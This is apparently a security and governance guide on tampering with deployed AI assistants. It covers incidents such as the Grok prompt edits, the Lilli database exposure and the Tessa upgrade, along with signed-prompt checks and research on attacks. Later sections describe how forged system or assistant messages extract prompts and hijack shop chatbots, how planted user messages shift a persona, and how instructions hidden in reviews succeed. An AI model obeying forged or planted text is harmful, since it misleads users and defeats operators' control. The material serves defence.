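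The two results are consistent if errors do most harm when mixed with good answers. Pupils soon stop trusting a tutor that is always wrong but keep trusting one that is usually right. The most damaging alteration to a tutor's content would then be a narrow one, such as a wrong method for a single topic. Neither study tested this directly, and Li and colleagues did not assign participants fully at random.

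Younger pupils may be easier to mislead than the adults in the statistics study. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots in workshops. Some of the 10- to 13-year-olds deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because they thought a chatbot was trustworthy if it did what its maker intended. A child who thinks this way might notice an AI tutor's odd answers and assume the school intended them.

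Ozturk and colleagues also review earlier findings that children often overestimate what conversational agents know and that learners accepted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. An edit that stopped an AI tutor from expressing uncertainty could therefore make its ordinary mistakes more harmful, even if it caused no new ones.

Tampering can also be mistaken for a chatbot's ordinary errors. *EduWild* (2026), which examines chatbots that teachers set up themselves, lists faults such as praising a pupil who has written that 7 × 8 = 54, or rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the model answer. If several pupils make the same unusual mistake in the same week, that is better evidence of tampering than a single bad reply, and the teacher who marks their work is most likely to notice it.

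An expert who reads the replies as they go out could act sooner. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human experts supervised LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. The supervised model did as well as human tutors, who helped 94.9% of pupils correct a misconception. Hints written in advance helped 86.8%. Such supervision would catch many altered replies before a pupil saw them, but it takes an expert's time in every session, and saving teachers' time is one of the main reasons to buy an AI tutor.

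Slanted content is harder to find than wrong content because there is no answer key to check it against. A history tutor could give only one side's reasons for a war, using only true sentences, and students' test marks would not fall. Current models are vulnerable to this kind of tampering. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, they followed planted instructions to misreport a source more often than they resisted them. A parent who reads a conversation at home or a teacher who sees the same argument in thirty essays might notice the slant after some weeks, but quite possibly nobody would.

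Pupils are poorly placed to notice or object to changes in an AI tutor. A customer who dislikes a shop's assistant can go elsewhere, but a pupil uses the tutor her school has chosen, often for graded work. She may be new to the subject and have nothing to compare the tutor with. If she does complain, she has to complain to the school that told her to trust the tutor. A school therefore can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its tutor hasn't been altered.

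### Customer service

Several well-known stories about hijacked customer service bots are false or concern something else. In April 2026, Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* examined viral posts claiming that users had turned McDonald's support assistant into a free programming tool. A source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were probably fraudulent. The denial comes from one unnamed person, but the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. A month earlier, Chipotle had dismissed a nearly identical story about its own bot, which the company says does not use generative AI.

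The same article also describes real cases. In late 2023, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its sales bot to agree to sell him a $76,000 car for $1. But he changed only his own conversation, so no other customer received a false price.

A bias in recommendations is the mildest of the changes that would reach other customers. It is also the hardest for customers to notice, since each of them sees one plausible suggestion and never learns what an unbiased assistant would have offered. In the shopping experiments by Sabour and colleagues, few participants mentioned any suspicion. The shop could notice more easily than its customers, because a buyer or an analyst could see in the weekly figures that one supplier's sales had jumped without a price cut or a promotion. But a bias towards products sold elsewhere would show up only as a fall in sales, which could have many causes.

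Customers discover false statements about policy when they try to rely on them. This may happen the next day for a delivery fee, but months later for a warranty or a refund claimed after a journey. Refund staff are best placed to notice the problem, because they will hear several customers quote the same nonexistent rule.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024, shows that a business is likely to pay when its chatbot misinforms a customer. The airline's chatbot described a discount procedure that did not exist, and the customer bought full-price tickets believing he would get part of the money back. The airline refused the refund, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity outside its control. Fast Company reports that a Canadian civil tribunal rejected that defence and held the airline responsible for the statements on its website.

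Nobody had tampered with Air Canada's chatbot, and a tribunal might treat an intruder's edit differently. But the customer's position would be the same, because he would have dealt only with the company's website and could not have told a model's error from an altered instruction. A prudent operator will assume that it must honour the false statement or compensate the customer, and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Even a small refund becomes expensive if the assistant falsely offers it to a thousand people.

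Redirection to fraud is the most serious of these changes for the individual. An attacker need only alter one telephone number or payment link in the assistant's instructions or in a document it retrieves. A customer who uses it may lose money and personal data within minutes, and has good reason to trust it because it came from the shop's own chat. She may find out only when the real company has no record of her payment. Her bank or the staff on the genuine helpline may be the first to hear of the fraud, so the operator depends on them to tell whoever runs the assistant.

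In 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant without altering how it behaved towards other people. They requested password resets for accounts that were not theirs. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that the tool worked as intended and that a bug in separate code failed to verify an email address properly. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), the attackers could not take over accounts protected by two-factor authentication. They misused the assistant's power to reset passwords, and the remedy is for ordinary software to check identity before any reset goes out.

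The case does provide a rare dated example of how long a problem with a deployed assistant can last. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach on 17 April 2026 and its discovery on 31 May, 44 days later. Engadget cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. A shop or school with no security staff may not discover a problem any faster.

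### A worked risk assessment for a school tutor

Suppose that someone alters one of the instructions of the maths tutor described earlier without the school's knowledge. If $P$ pupils use the tutor on a school day, with one conversation each, and the change affects a share $s$ of conversations and lasts $D$ school days before discovery, the number of affected conversations is

$$N = P \times s \times D.$$

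Every input below is an assumption made for illustration. The school has 600 pupils, of whom 120 use the tutor each day. Severity runs from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (a danger to a pupil's safety).

| Alteration | Share affected (assumed) | School days until discovery (assumed) | Affected conversations | Severity (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a paid outside app | 100% | 3 | 360 | 1 |
| Gives finished answers instead of hints | 50% | 10 | 600 | 2 |
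| Teaches a wrong method in one topic | 10% | 30 | 360 | 3 |
| No longer refers distress to the teacher | 0.5% | 60 | 36 | 5 |

Fewer pupils than conversations are affected, because some pupils use the tutor more than once. If all 600 are equally likely to use it on any day, each has a 20% chance of doing so and, with finished answers, a 10% chance of an affected conversation. After ten days the expected number of pupils affected at least once is $600 \times (1 - 0.9^{10})$, or about 391. Equal use is a more reasonable assumption for homework than for distress. A few pupils might account for most of the 36 missed referrals, in which case the tutor would have failed the same children repeatedly.

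Days until discovery is the least certain input. The estimate of thirty school days for the wrong method is about six weeks, close to the 44 days that passed at Meta. It may be too pessimistic if pupils report errors as often as the adults in the statistics study, because the school would then receive nearly two reports a day from the 12 affected conversations. But those adults had a reporting button and a bonus, so pupils may report less often. At a tenth of the adults' rate, the school would receive about five reports in six weeks.

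Ordinary errors would add to these and make the pattern harder to see. In a commentary on a supervised trial of AI tutoring, No More Marking discusses a rate of one error per thousand messages and suggests that a lesson might contain 50 messages. At that rate, about 5% of conversations would contain an error even without tampering, or roughly six a day in this school. With the same low reporting rate, these errors would produce about three reports in six weeks, and the altered tutor would bring the total to eight. A teacher who hears about them one at a time might not react, but someone who logs each report by topic could see that five of the eight concern the same method.

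It is tempting to multiply conversations by severity and rank the results. That would give 1,200 for finished answers and 180 for missed referrals, which puts the least dangerous half of the problem first. The severity numbers only show an order, and nothing makes one missed referral equal to two and a half completed worksheets. A school can instead decide how many affected conversations it would tolerate, $T$, and work out how quickly it must discover each change:

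$$D_{\max} = \frac{T}{P \times s}.$$

The school has five school days to find the change if it would accept 60 conversations with a wrong method, but less than two if it would accept no more than one missed referral. Pupils are unlikely to report a referral that never happened, and a teacher who receives none may assume that no pupil needs help. The school would have to send the tutor a made-up message of distress every day and check that the named teacher is alerted, or use separate software that alerts the teacher whatever the model replies.

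## Controlling changes to instructions and vendor updates

Each alteration in the school example required changing only a line or two of the tutor's system prompt. Such an edit reaches every user and lasts until someone reverses it. Replacing the model's weights would affect as many people, but an intruder would need technical skill and access to large model files. New program code usually has to go through a software release, which many organisations review and test, but an employee may be able to change the system prompt in a text box on a vendor's dashboard without a release.

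Operators like system prompts for the same reason. Drew Breunig reviewed the 17,000-word prompt of Anthropic's assistant Claude in 2025 and found many quick fixes for problems that had appeared after launch, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. One stated who the US president was, because Claude's training data ended before the inauguration. A clinic may need to correct a wrong telephone number within minutes. If the correction takes a week because of the clinic's controls, staff will look for ways around them.

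### Grok and the edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that one user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another about a baseball player's salary. The remarks then stopped, and someone deleted many of the replies.

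xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published a statement, which VentureBeat quotes in full. The company said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or explain how they had done it. It announced three remedies:

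- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad replies that automated systems had missed.

Three months earlier, in February 2025, users had noticed a similar edit to Grok's prompt, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin told users an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. The company said it had a review process in place by May, but its servers evidently still accepted unreviewed text.

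The remedies did not prevent another failure in July. At about 11 pm on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into Grok, and the update brought back a set of old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, the update was live for 16 hours. xAI also said it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, so it must have left the chatbot running for at least about three hours after that.

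This time the instructions came in through code rather than an unauthorised edit, so a rule that employees must not modify the prompt without review may never have applied. Publishing the prompts did not help either. The developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. Outsiders cannot judge whether the extra review checks work, because an edit that a check stops never becomes public. In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat abusive text from their own profiles, but they did so without changing the system prompt.

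### Lilli and the prompts in the database

Lilli is an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff of more than 43,000. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at Lilli without a login or inside knowledge. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent exploited SQL injection, a decades-old kind of database flaw, and had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours.

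The same database held Lilli's system prompts, along with staff conversations and files. CodeWall's post lists "95 configs across 12 model types". Jon Iwry, in Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), describes them as 95 writable system prompts, though some may have held other settings. CodeWall said an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single command. It did not say its agent had changed any, and nobody has reported an alteration.

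McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) reports that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention prompts. A firm can establish that nobody accessed its clients' data without checking whether anyone changed its assistant's instructions, so it needs to check both.

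Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, considers the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope poorly evidenced, because CodeWall did not separate what its agent could have reached from what it actually opened or copied. He also rejects CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Whether it does depends on how the organisation logs its database and keeps old versions of its settings. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that CodeWall had a commercial interest in a dramatic story. However, CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the company's post before publication.

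Even on the most sceptical reading, the case matters to anyone who stores prompts alongside ordinary data. Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. A school or clinic will also have undiscovered flaws, so it should ensure that write access to the database is not enough to change what the assistant does.

### Tessa and the vendor's upgrade

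The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website in February 2022. University researchers had written every reply in advance and tested this version in a six-month clinical trial, according to Futurism. Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added generative AI to its products later in 2022, and Tessa began generating some of its answers.

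In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. It gave her weight-loss tips, including a daily calorie limit. A focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that the psychologist Alexis Conason got similar replies. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots.

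The charity and the vendor disagree about whether NEDA had authorised the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told Michigan Public (*An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023) that Cass had never told NEDA about the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them. Michiel Rauws, who runs Cass, said that the new question-and-answer feature was part of NEDA's contract. He also told the Wall Street Journal that it had performed well in most cases and had encouraged users to consult their healthcare provider. If Rauws is right about the contract, the upgrade was not a covert alteration as defined here, though people with eating disorders received the same advice either way.

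In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity had already sent in screenshots of Tessa telling her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws said this advice came from the scripted replies, not generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said her team had not written it. If both are right, someone else added it to the script, and a dated record of changes would have shown who. Rauws also said that NEDA itself had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant.

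NEDA's first response to Maxwell shows how an operator can wrongly dismiss a report when it does not know which version it is running. A vice-president of the charity had said that Tessa "can't go off script", probably describing the version that the researchers had tested. She publicly called Maxwell's account a lie, then apologised after seeing the screenshots.

More than 2,500 people had used Tessa by then, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them received dieting advice. The screenshots prove that a live service gave dangerous replies, but not that any particular patient became ill because of those replies.

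### Controls on the system prompt

An operator should first put its prompts under version control, in software that keeps every version with its date, author and the reason for the change. The prompts should be stored separately from the database that holds conversations and user accounts, and the live assistant should have permission to read them but not to change them. This would have prevented an intruder who got into Lilli's database from rewriting the instructions, though not from stealing conversations.

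Permission to edit an assistant's instructions should be separate from permission to release the changes. A teacher who wants an AI maths tutor to give shorter hints can draft the new wording, but the draft should have no effect until somebody else releases it from a different account. The same rule has to cover the vendor's support staff, who can often edit every customer's prompt.

That other person should review the change properly, with the old and new wording side by side, the reason for the change, and the results of a probe set (a fixed collection of test conversations). The reviewer has to ask what the new sentence would make the assistant favour, leave out or stop doing, as well as check for offensive or manipulative language, because a harmless-looking goal can also steer users, as in the Google DeepMind experiments. A therapist or teacher may judge those effects better than a programmer.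 Researchers have also shown that ready-made prompts from public marketplaces can carry poisoned instructions, so an operator should review a downloaded prompt as closely as one written by a stranger.

Two people can approve a corrected telephone number in a few minutes if the school has named several possible reviewers. In an emergency, one person acting alone should be able to switch the assistant off, but not to write new instructions for it.

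These rules depend on people following them, and in May 2025 someone at xAI did not. The operator can enforce them by having approvers sign the text digitally and setting the server to refuse any text without valid signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the server requires signatures from two people, an employee acting alone cannot release even an urgent or well-meant edit.

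A small school may have only a dashboard from a plugin company and nobody who can set up signatures. It can still limit editing to two named accounts, turn on two-factor authentication, and keep a dated copy of the approved prompt where the plugin company cannot reach it. A staff member can compare that copy with the dashboard every week. This check would reveal a careless or unauthorised edit within days, but not whether the plugin company sends the model the text that the dashboard displays.

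### One fingerprint check, step by step

When the school approves version 12 of its maths tutor's prompt, the release software first computes the text's fingerprint, a short value that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 letters and digits, which begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same fingerprint.

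The software makes a record $r = (a, v, H(p))$, where $a$ is the name of the assistant, $v$ is the version number and $H(p)$ is the fingerprint of the approved text $p$. The deputy head and the head of maths each sign the record with their own secret key, which they keep on a device away from the server. The server has only the two public keys.

Each time the tutor loads its instructions, the server receives some text $p'$, which may or may not be the approved one. It uses $p'$ only if all of these hold:

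1. Both signatures on the record $r$ are valid.
2. The record names the maths tutor.
3. The version number $v$ is at least as high as the last one the server accepted.
4. The fingerprints match, so that $H(p') = H(p)$.

Suppose an intruder gets into the store and changes "never give the finished answer" to "give the finished answer if asked". The fingerprint of the new text no longer matches, so the server rejects it and keeps using the last text that passed. It also alerts the deputy head and the IT manager. At least one of them should be unable to edit prompts, or the person who made the change might be the only one to hear about it. If no approved text is available, the page closes the chat and shows pupils which teacher to contact.

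The intruder could also replace the stored fingerprint, but he could not forge the signatures, because the secret keys are kept elsewhere. He could put back version 9, which has valid signatures, but its version number would reveal the switch. Old instructions are a danger, as the July failure at xAI showed. If the school wants to return to an earlier text, it signs that text again as version 13.

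The server should check the complete instructions just before sending them to the model. xAI's old instructions arrived through program code, so a check of the prompt file alone could have passed while Grok received something else. Details that vary between conversations, such as the date or the pupil's year group, would change the fingerprint every time. The software can check the fixed text first, then fill in these details from short lists of permitted values.

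Operators also need to prevent false alarms. A text editor may change the invisible characters that mark the end of a line, which changes the prompt's fingerprint even though the wording is the same. After a few false alarms, staff may start to ignore alerts, so the release software should save every prompt in one fixed format before anyone signs it.

The check defends well against an intruder in the prompt store. Other people can still get past it:

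| Who | How they could defeat the check | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Both approvers, or a thief with both keys | Sign a harmful text | Regular tests of the assistant's replies |
| An author whose edit looks harmless | Persuade the approvers to sign it | A reviewer who knows the subject, and tests before release |
| A server administrator | Remove the check or replace the public keys | A second check on a system that the administrator does not control |
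| Staff or an intruder at the intermediary | Change the text after it has left the server | Checks on the services that deliver the model |
| A vendor that runs both the assistant and the check | Report a match whatever text is running | Tests by the school itself |

The last row describes many schools and clinics, because they buy the whole assistant from a vendor. Their fingerprint check is only as trustworthy as that vendor, though it still protects against an intruder or a careless employee at the vendor. A matching fingerprint does not verify the model's weights. Signing can also protect model files, but that is a separate check.

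### Holding vendor updates for testing

Other parts of an assistant can change even when its operator fully controls the prompt. An upgrade to the chatbot Tessa changed how it produced answers, so a fingerprint of its old script could have kept matching.

The best protection is to keep an update away from users until the operator has tested it. The vendor installs the new version on a separate copy of the assistant, and the operator runs its probe set on both versions. A clinician or teacher then reads the replies that differ. If they are acceptable, the operator can release the update to staff first and then to everyone, keeping the old version ready in case it needs to be restored. Where the assistant relies on another company's model, the vendor should request a fixed, dated version if the company offers one, because otherwise the model may change without the vendor doing anything. For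 example, ChatGPT began to flatter its users in April 2025 after an update that OpenAI had not announced, according to Platformer.

Some updates need more than a comparison of test replies. Tessa's clinical trial had covered a chatbot that could give only replies written by experts. Researchers who reviewed more than 52,000 comments from that chatbot's users found that its biggest weakness was its limited ability to handle unexpected messages. Generative answers, which Cass may well have seen as the solution, removed the restriction that had made Tessa safe enough to offer, and the trial results no longer applied to what patients were using. A clinic should treat a chatbot changed in this way as a new product and evaluate it from the beginning.

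Holding updates has a drawback, because a delayed security fix leaves a known vulnerability open. McKinsey was right to repair Lilli at once. An operator can install urgent security fixes immediately and test the assistant straight afterwards, while holding changes to the model, instructions or features. This works only if the vendor says which kind of change each update contains.

Many vendors run one version for all their customers and cannot hold an update for a single school. The school can instead ask for advance notice in the contract, a way to turn off new features, and early access to a test copy. If the vendor refuses all three, the school has to rely on its own regular tests, which find changes only after they have reached pupils. That may be acceptable for a homework helper, but a charity whose assistant talks to people with eating disorders would do better to choose another vendor.

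### Whether to publish the prompt

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders look for problems that the operator has missed or does not want to mention. Users found the February 2025 edit to Grok because xAI let them see the prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported in July that Grok had new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI made this change itself, so an internal reviewer would presumably have approved it, but users could see it and object. After the May incident, the AI Futures Project argued in *Make The Prompt Public* that companies should publish their prompts because people have a right to know what an AI is doing.

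However, a published prompt may differ from the one the assistant is running. When Willison compared xAI's July explanation with its published prompt history, he noticed a missing line only because the company had already quoted it. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand at the time, and Willison suggested publishing each one automatically as it went live. That would prevent forgotten updates, but a company could still publish one prompt and run another.

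Published prompts may also be incomplete. Anthropic has published prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) explains that they do not apply to assistants that businesses build on Claude. Willison found that the published text also left out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

Asking an assistant for its prompt is not a reliable way to check its instructions. In July 2025, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, reported that it would not reveal its instructions. Willison first took this as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display fault. When another user obtained a prompt, Willison noted that Grok might have found the ordinary version's text through a web search. Grok also gave users an explanation of the May incident, including the supposed wording of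 the edit. A model can invent such details, so an investigator should rely on the operator's records.

Few model companies publish their prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, listed only Anthropic and xAI as doing so, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. By April 2026, Willison (2026) was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had stopped publishing or fallen behind, or Willison did not count what it published. Outsiders could no longer assume that xAI was keeping its May 2025 promise.

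Publishing the assistant's instructions has few drawbacks for a school or clinic and is usually worthwhile. An attacker could study them for weaknesses, but an operator should assume that determined users can extract a prompt anyway and never put passwords or personal data in it. Few strangers will read a school tutor's instructions, but a parent or teacher might notice that the rule about referring distressed pupils for help has disappeared. If the school automatically publishes each version with its date and fingerprint, an inspector with access to the server can later compare it with the text in use. A shop that has told its assistant to favour own-brand goods would have to either disclose that instruction or publish a false prompt, which any employee with access to the real one could expose.

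## Protecting the conversation from forged and planted messages

Anyone who can add or alter messages in a conversation can shift the assistant's persona, even if the operator has locked the system prompt. The model infers how to behave from its whole context, not only from the prompt. If an AI tutor's earlier replies were curt, for example, another curt reply becomes more likely because it fits the text the model has just read.

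Third parties can tamper with a conversation by forging messages or planting them. A forged message has a false label. For example, the software may present a line as the assistant's earlier reply although the assistant never wrote it. A planted message may have the ordinary label of a user's message, but somebody put it there to steer later replies.

### Shifting a persona with user messages

Sandhan and colleagues tested planted messages. In their threat model, the attacker can only add user messages and cannot change the assistant's replies, the model's weights or the system prompt in which the operator sets the persona. The paper's example prompt even included an instruction to keep the persona if a user maliciously tried to change it.

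The researchers described each persona by the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and irritability). Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about themselves before and after the attack, which gave each trait a score from 1 to 5. The measure of success is the average shift in the attacker's chosen direction, as a percentage of the largest possible shift, which is 4 points:

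$$\text{Success} = \frac{100}{4k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\bigl(0,\; d_i\,(\text{after}_i - \text{before}_i)\bigr)$$

Here $k$ is the number of traits the attacker wants to change, and $d_i$ is $+1$ for a trait to raise and $-1$ for a trait to lower. Suppose an attacker wants to make a tutor less agreeable and less conscientious. Agreeableness falls 2.4 points, from 4.6 to 2.2, and conscientiousness falls 1.2 points, from 4.4 to 3.2. The total is 3.6 out of a possible 8, so the success score is 45%. A trait that shifts in the wrong direction counts as zero, so it doesn't cancel out a successful shift in another trait.

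On the questionnaires, planted messages shifted most models by around 80%. Shifts on one 44-item questionnaire ranged from 45% for ChatHaruhi, a role-playing model, to 96% for DeepSeek-V3. MedGemma, a medical model, shifted by 71%. Unrelated filler text shifted models by no more than about 7%, so conversation length alone did not explain the effect. More planted messages produced larger shifts, and changing one trait usually changed others too.

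The shifts were much smaller in tasks closer to real work. Four of the models responded to 30 to 45 scenarios from mental health support, tutoring and customer support. The largest shifts, for Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, were about 30%, or 1.2 points on the five-point scale, compared with 3.2 points for a shift of 80%. GPT-4o had shifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku on the 44-item questionnaire but shifted less in the scenarios, so an operator should not choose a model by its answers to a personality test.

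Three graduate students rated the replies without knowing which model had written them or whether an attack had taken place. Their ratings correlated closely with GPT-5's (0.87). The effect of the attack varied across the paper's four examples. A customer service reply from DeepSeek-V3 fell from 5 to 2 for agreeableness because it proposed answering a sarcastic customer with sharper remarks. A tutoring reply from GPT-4o fell from 4 to 3 for openness, and one from Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed at 3 for extraversion. A mental health reply from Gemini 2.0 Flash became calmer, the opposite of what the attacker intended.

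The scenarios asked each model how it would handle a situation, and the raters scored personality traits, not whether the reply would hurt a patient or mislead a pupil.

The attack left the models' other abilities largely intact. Accuracy on three sets of maths and common-sense questions fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. A school that checked only whether its AI tutor still answered maths questions correctly would probably miss the change.

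Sandhan and colleagues also tried three defences that work by changing the text the model reads:

- They added examples of answers that fitted the original persona. This slowed the shift but did not stop it, and matching the length of a large attack would be impractical.
- They placed warnings about manipulation before and after the user's message. This worked best at first, then failed once the attacker had planted enough text.
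- They paraphrased the user's messages to disrupt the attack. Sometimes this restored the persona, but sometimes the paraphrase kept the attacker's meaning and the defence failed completely.

### Evidence from newer models

Those experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a test of the same attack on models released in 2026. The closest newer tests planted false facts. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny and Bayuningtyas, 2026) reports 500 sessions on each of three models. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted the false claim. GLM-4.5-Air adopted it in 15.8% of cases when it appeared to come from an authority in the system, and in 84.2% when a message ordered the model to treat it as true. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) reports a rate of 94.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under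 the same kind of order.

Resistance to false facts may not carry over to personas. A model that has learned the capital of France can reject a wrong answer, but it has learned no fact that would make a cold tutor incorrect. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) found this difference in smaller, older models. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini corrected a false fact, although some Qwen models did not. Planted preferences and instructions showed no sign of fading up to ten turns later. GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record is therefore encouraging for a tutor's facts but is little evidence about the tutor's manner.

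### Website chatbots that accepted forged history

Forging messages is easy if the operator's software accepts whatever conversation history the browser sends. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 chatbot plugins, which they found on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. The sites included those of local governments, universities, charities and shops. In a check of 200 sites, 125 had a working chatbot.

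Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 websites in 2024, took the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. A visitor could alter the assistant's earlier replies or invent new ones. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which have the same priority for the model as the operator's instructions. None of the plugins' dashboards showed these forgeries at the time, so a shop owner who read the logs would have seen a normal conversation.

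The researchers tested whether forged messages could get chatbots to reveal their system prompts on 300 live websites, working only within their own sessions. Asking for the prompt directly worked on 1% of sites. Using a forged system or assistant message worked on about 55%.

They then measured the effect of role separation, which means keeping each source's text under its proper label, on 11 models in a local copy of a shop. In one test, the attacker tried to make a sales assistant write computer code. The table gives the average number of successes in ten attempts. Only the five OpenAI models accepted additional system messages, so the first row covers only those five.

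| Label on the attacker's text | Basic system prompt | Prompt that forbids unrelated tasks | Prompt that also forbids coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 9.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Assistant | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| User | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The same instruction had much less effect when the software correctly labelled it as a user's message. A stricter prompt also helped, but even the strictest one failed about a quarter of the time against forged system messages. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but training a model to rank its sources gives little protection if an attacker can choose the rank of a message.

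Fifteen of the plugins had a second weakness. Their tools for copying text from the operator's web pages for the chatbot to use did not separate the shop's own descriptions from customers' reviews. Kaya and colleagues sampled 100 shops that used the most popular plugin and found customers' reviews or comments on product pages at 36 of them. They asked the chatbots at those shops about specific reviews or comments, and 13 gave details that only a review could have supplied. The true share among all shops using the plugin could be from about 7% to 21%. The researchers think they undercounted, because some chatbots refused to discuss customers. The figure measures exposure rather than attacks, because the researchers planted nothing on these sites.

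Labels also affected how often instructions hidden in a review succeeded. In the local tests, they succeeded in about one in ten attempts when the software labelled the review as a tool result, but in three or four in ten when it appended the review to the system prompt. Seven plugins gave such text system-level rank. Controls on what enters from web pages and documents need separate treatment, but a plugin's developer can correct the label immediately.

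The vendors' responses were mostly disappointing. In October 2024, the researchers told all eight that the conversation history could be forged, and four replied within three days. The vendor of the most popular plugin moved the history to its server by December. Another said that some customers' workflows relied on changing messages, so it added a warning to its logs but left the weakness in place. Kaya and colleagues report no complete fix from the other six. The seven plugins without a complete fix were on about 5,700 websites in April 2025. The researchers also warned the two most popular vendors that their plugins mixed reviews with trusted text, and neither acted.

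A school or clinic can find out which kind of plugin it has by asking the vendor where the conversation history is stored. A web developer can also look at what the browser sends with each new message. If the browser sends the earlier conversation too, the vendor should be able to explain how its server detects changes to that history.

### Whose conversation changes

A visitor who forges history in his own browser changes only the replies he receives. He may get a shop's chatbot to write code at the shop's expense, but the next customer's conversation starts from the shop's own instructions. To change another person's conversation, an attacker needs one of these:

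- **A compromised integration.** A learning platform that passes pupils' messages to the tutor can also add messages that the pupils never wrote. An intruder there could reach every pupil who uses it.
- **A compromised web page.** A malicious script on the page could change the history before it leaves a customer's browser. The two most popular WordPress plugins in the study had each accumulated more than ten publicly recorded flaws of the traditional kind, such as SQL injection. Kaya and colleagues did not test attacks that combined such flaws with forged history.
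- **A shared thread.** One pupil could plant messages in a chat and leave it open on a classroom tablet for the next. *VCT* (2026), which proposes a system of verifiable conversation records, also lists tampering with sharing links and exported transcripts among the threats.

Tools can let an attack in the attacker's own session affect other people. In another of Kaya and colleagues' tests, the attacker tried to make the assistant post a suspicious web address to a channel that the whole organisation could read. This succeeded in nearly four of ten attempts even when the attacker's text had the correct user label, and stricter system prompts made no difference. Results varied widely by model, and the Gemini models failed every time. Adding explicit rules to the tool's own instructions reduced the attacks' success rates across the researchers' tests by 40 to 75%. Having ordinary code set the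 channel and the permitted wording would be safer, because the model would then control neither.

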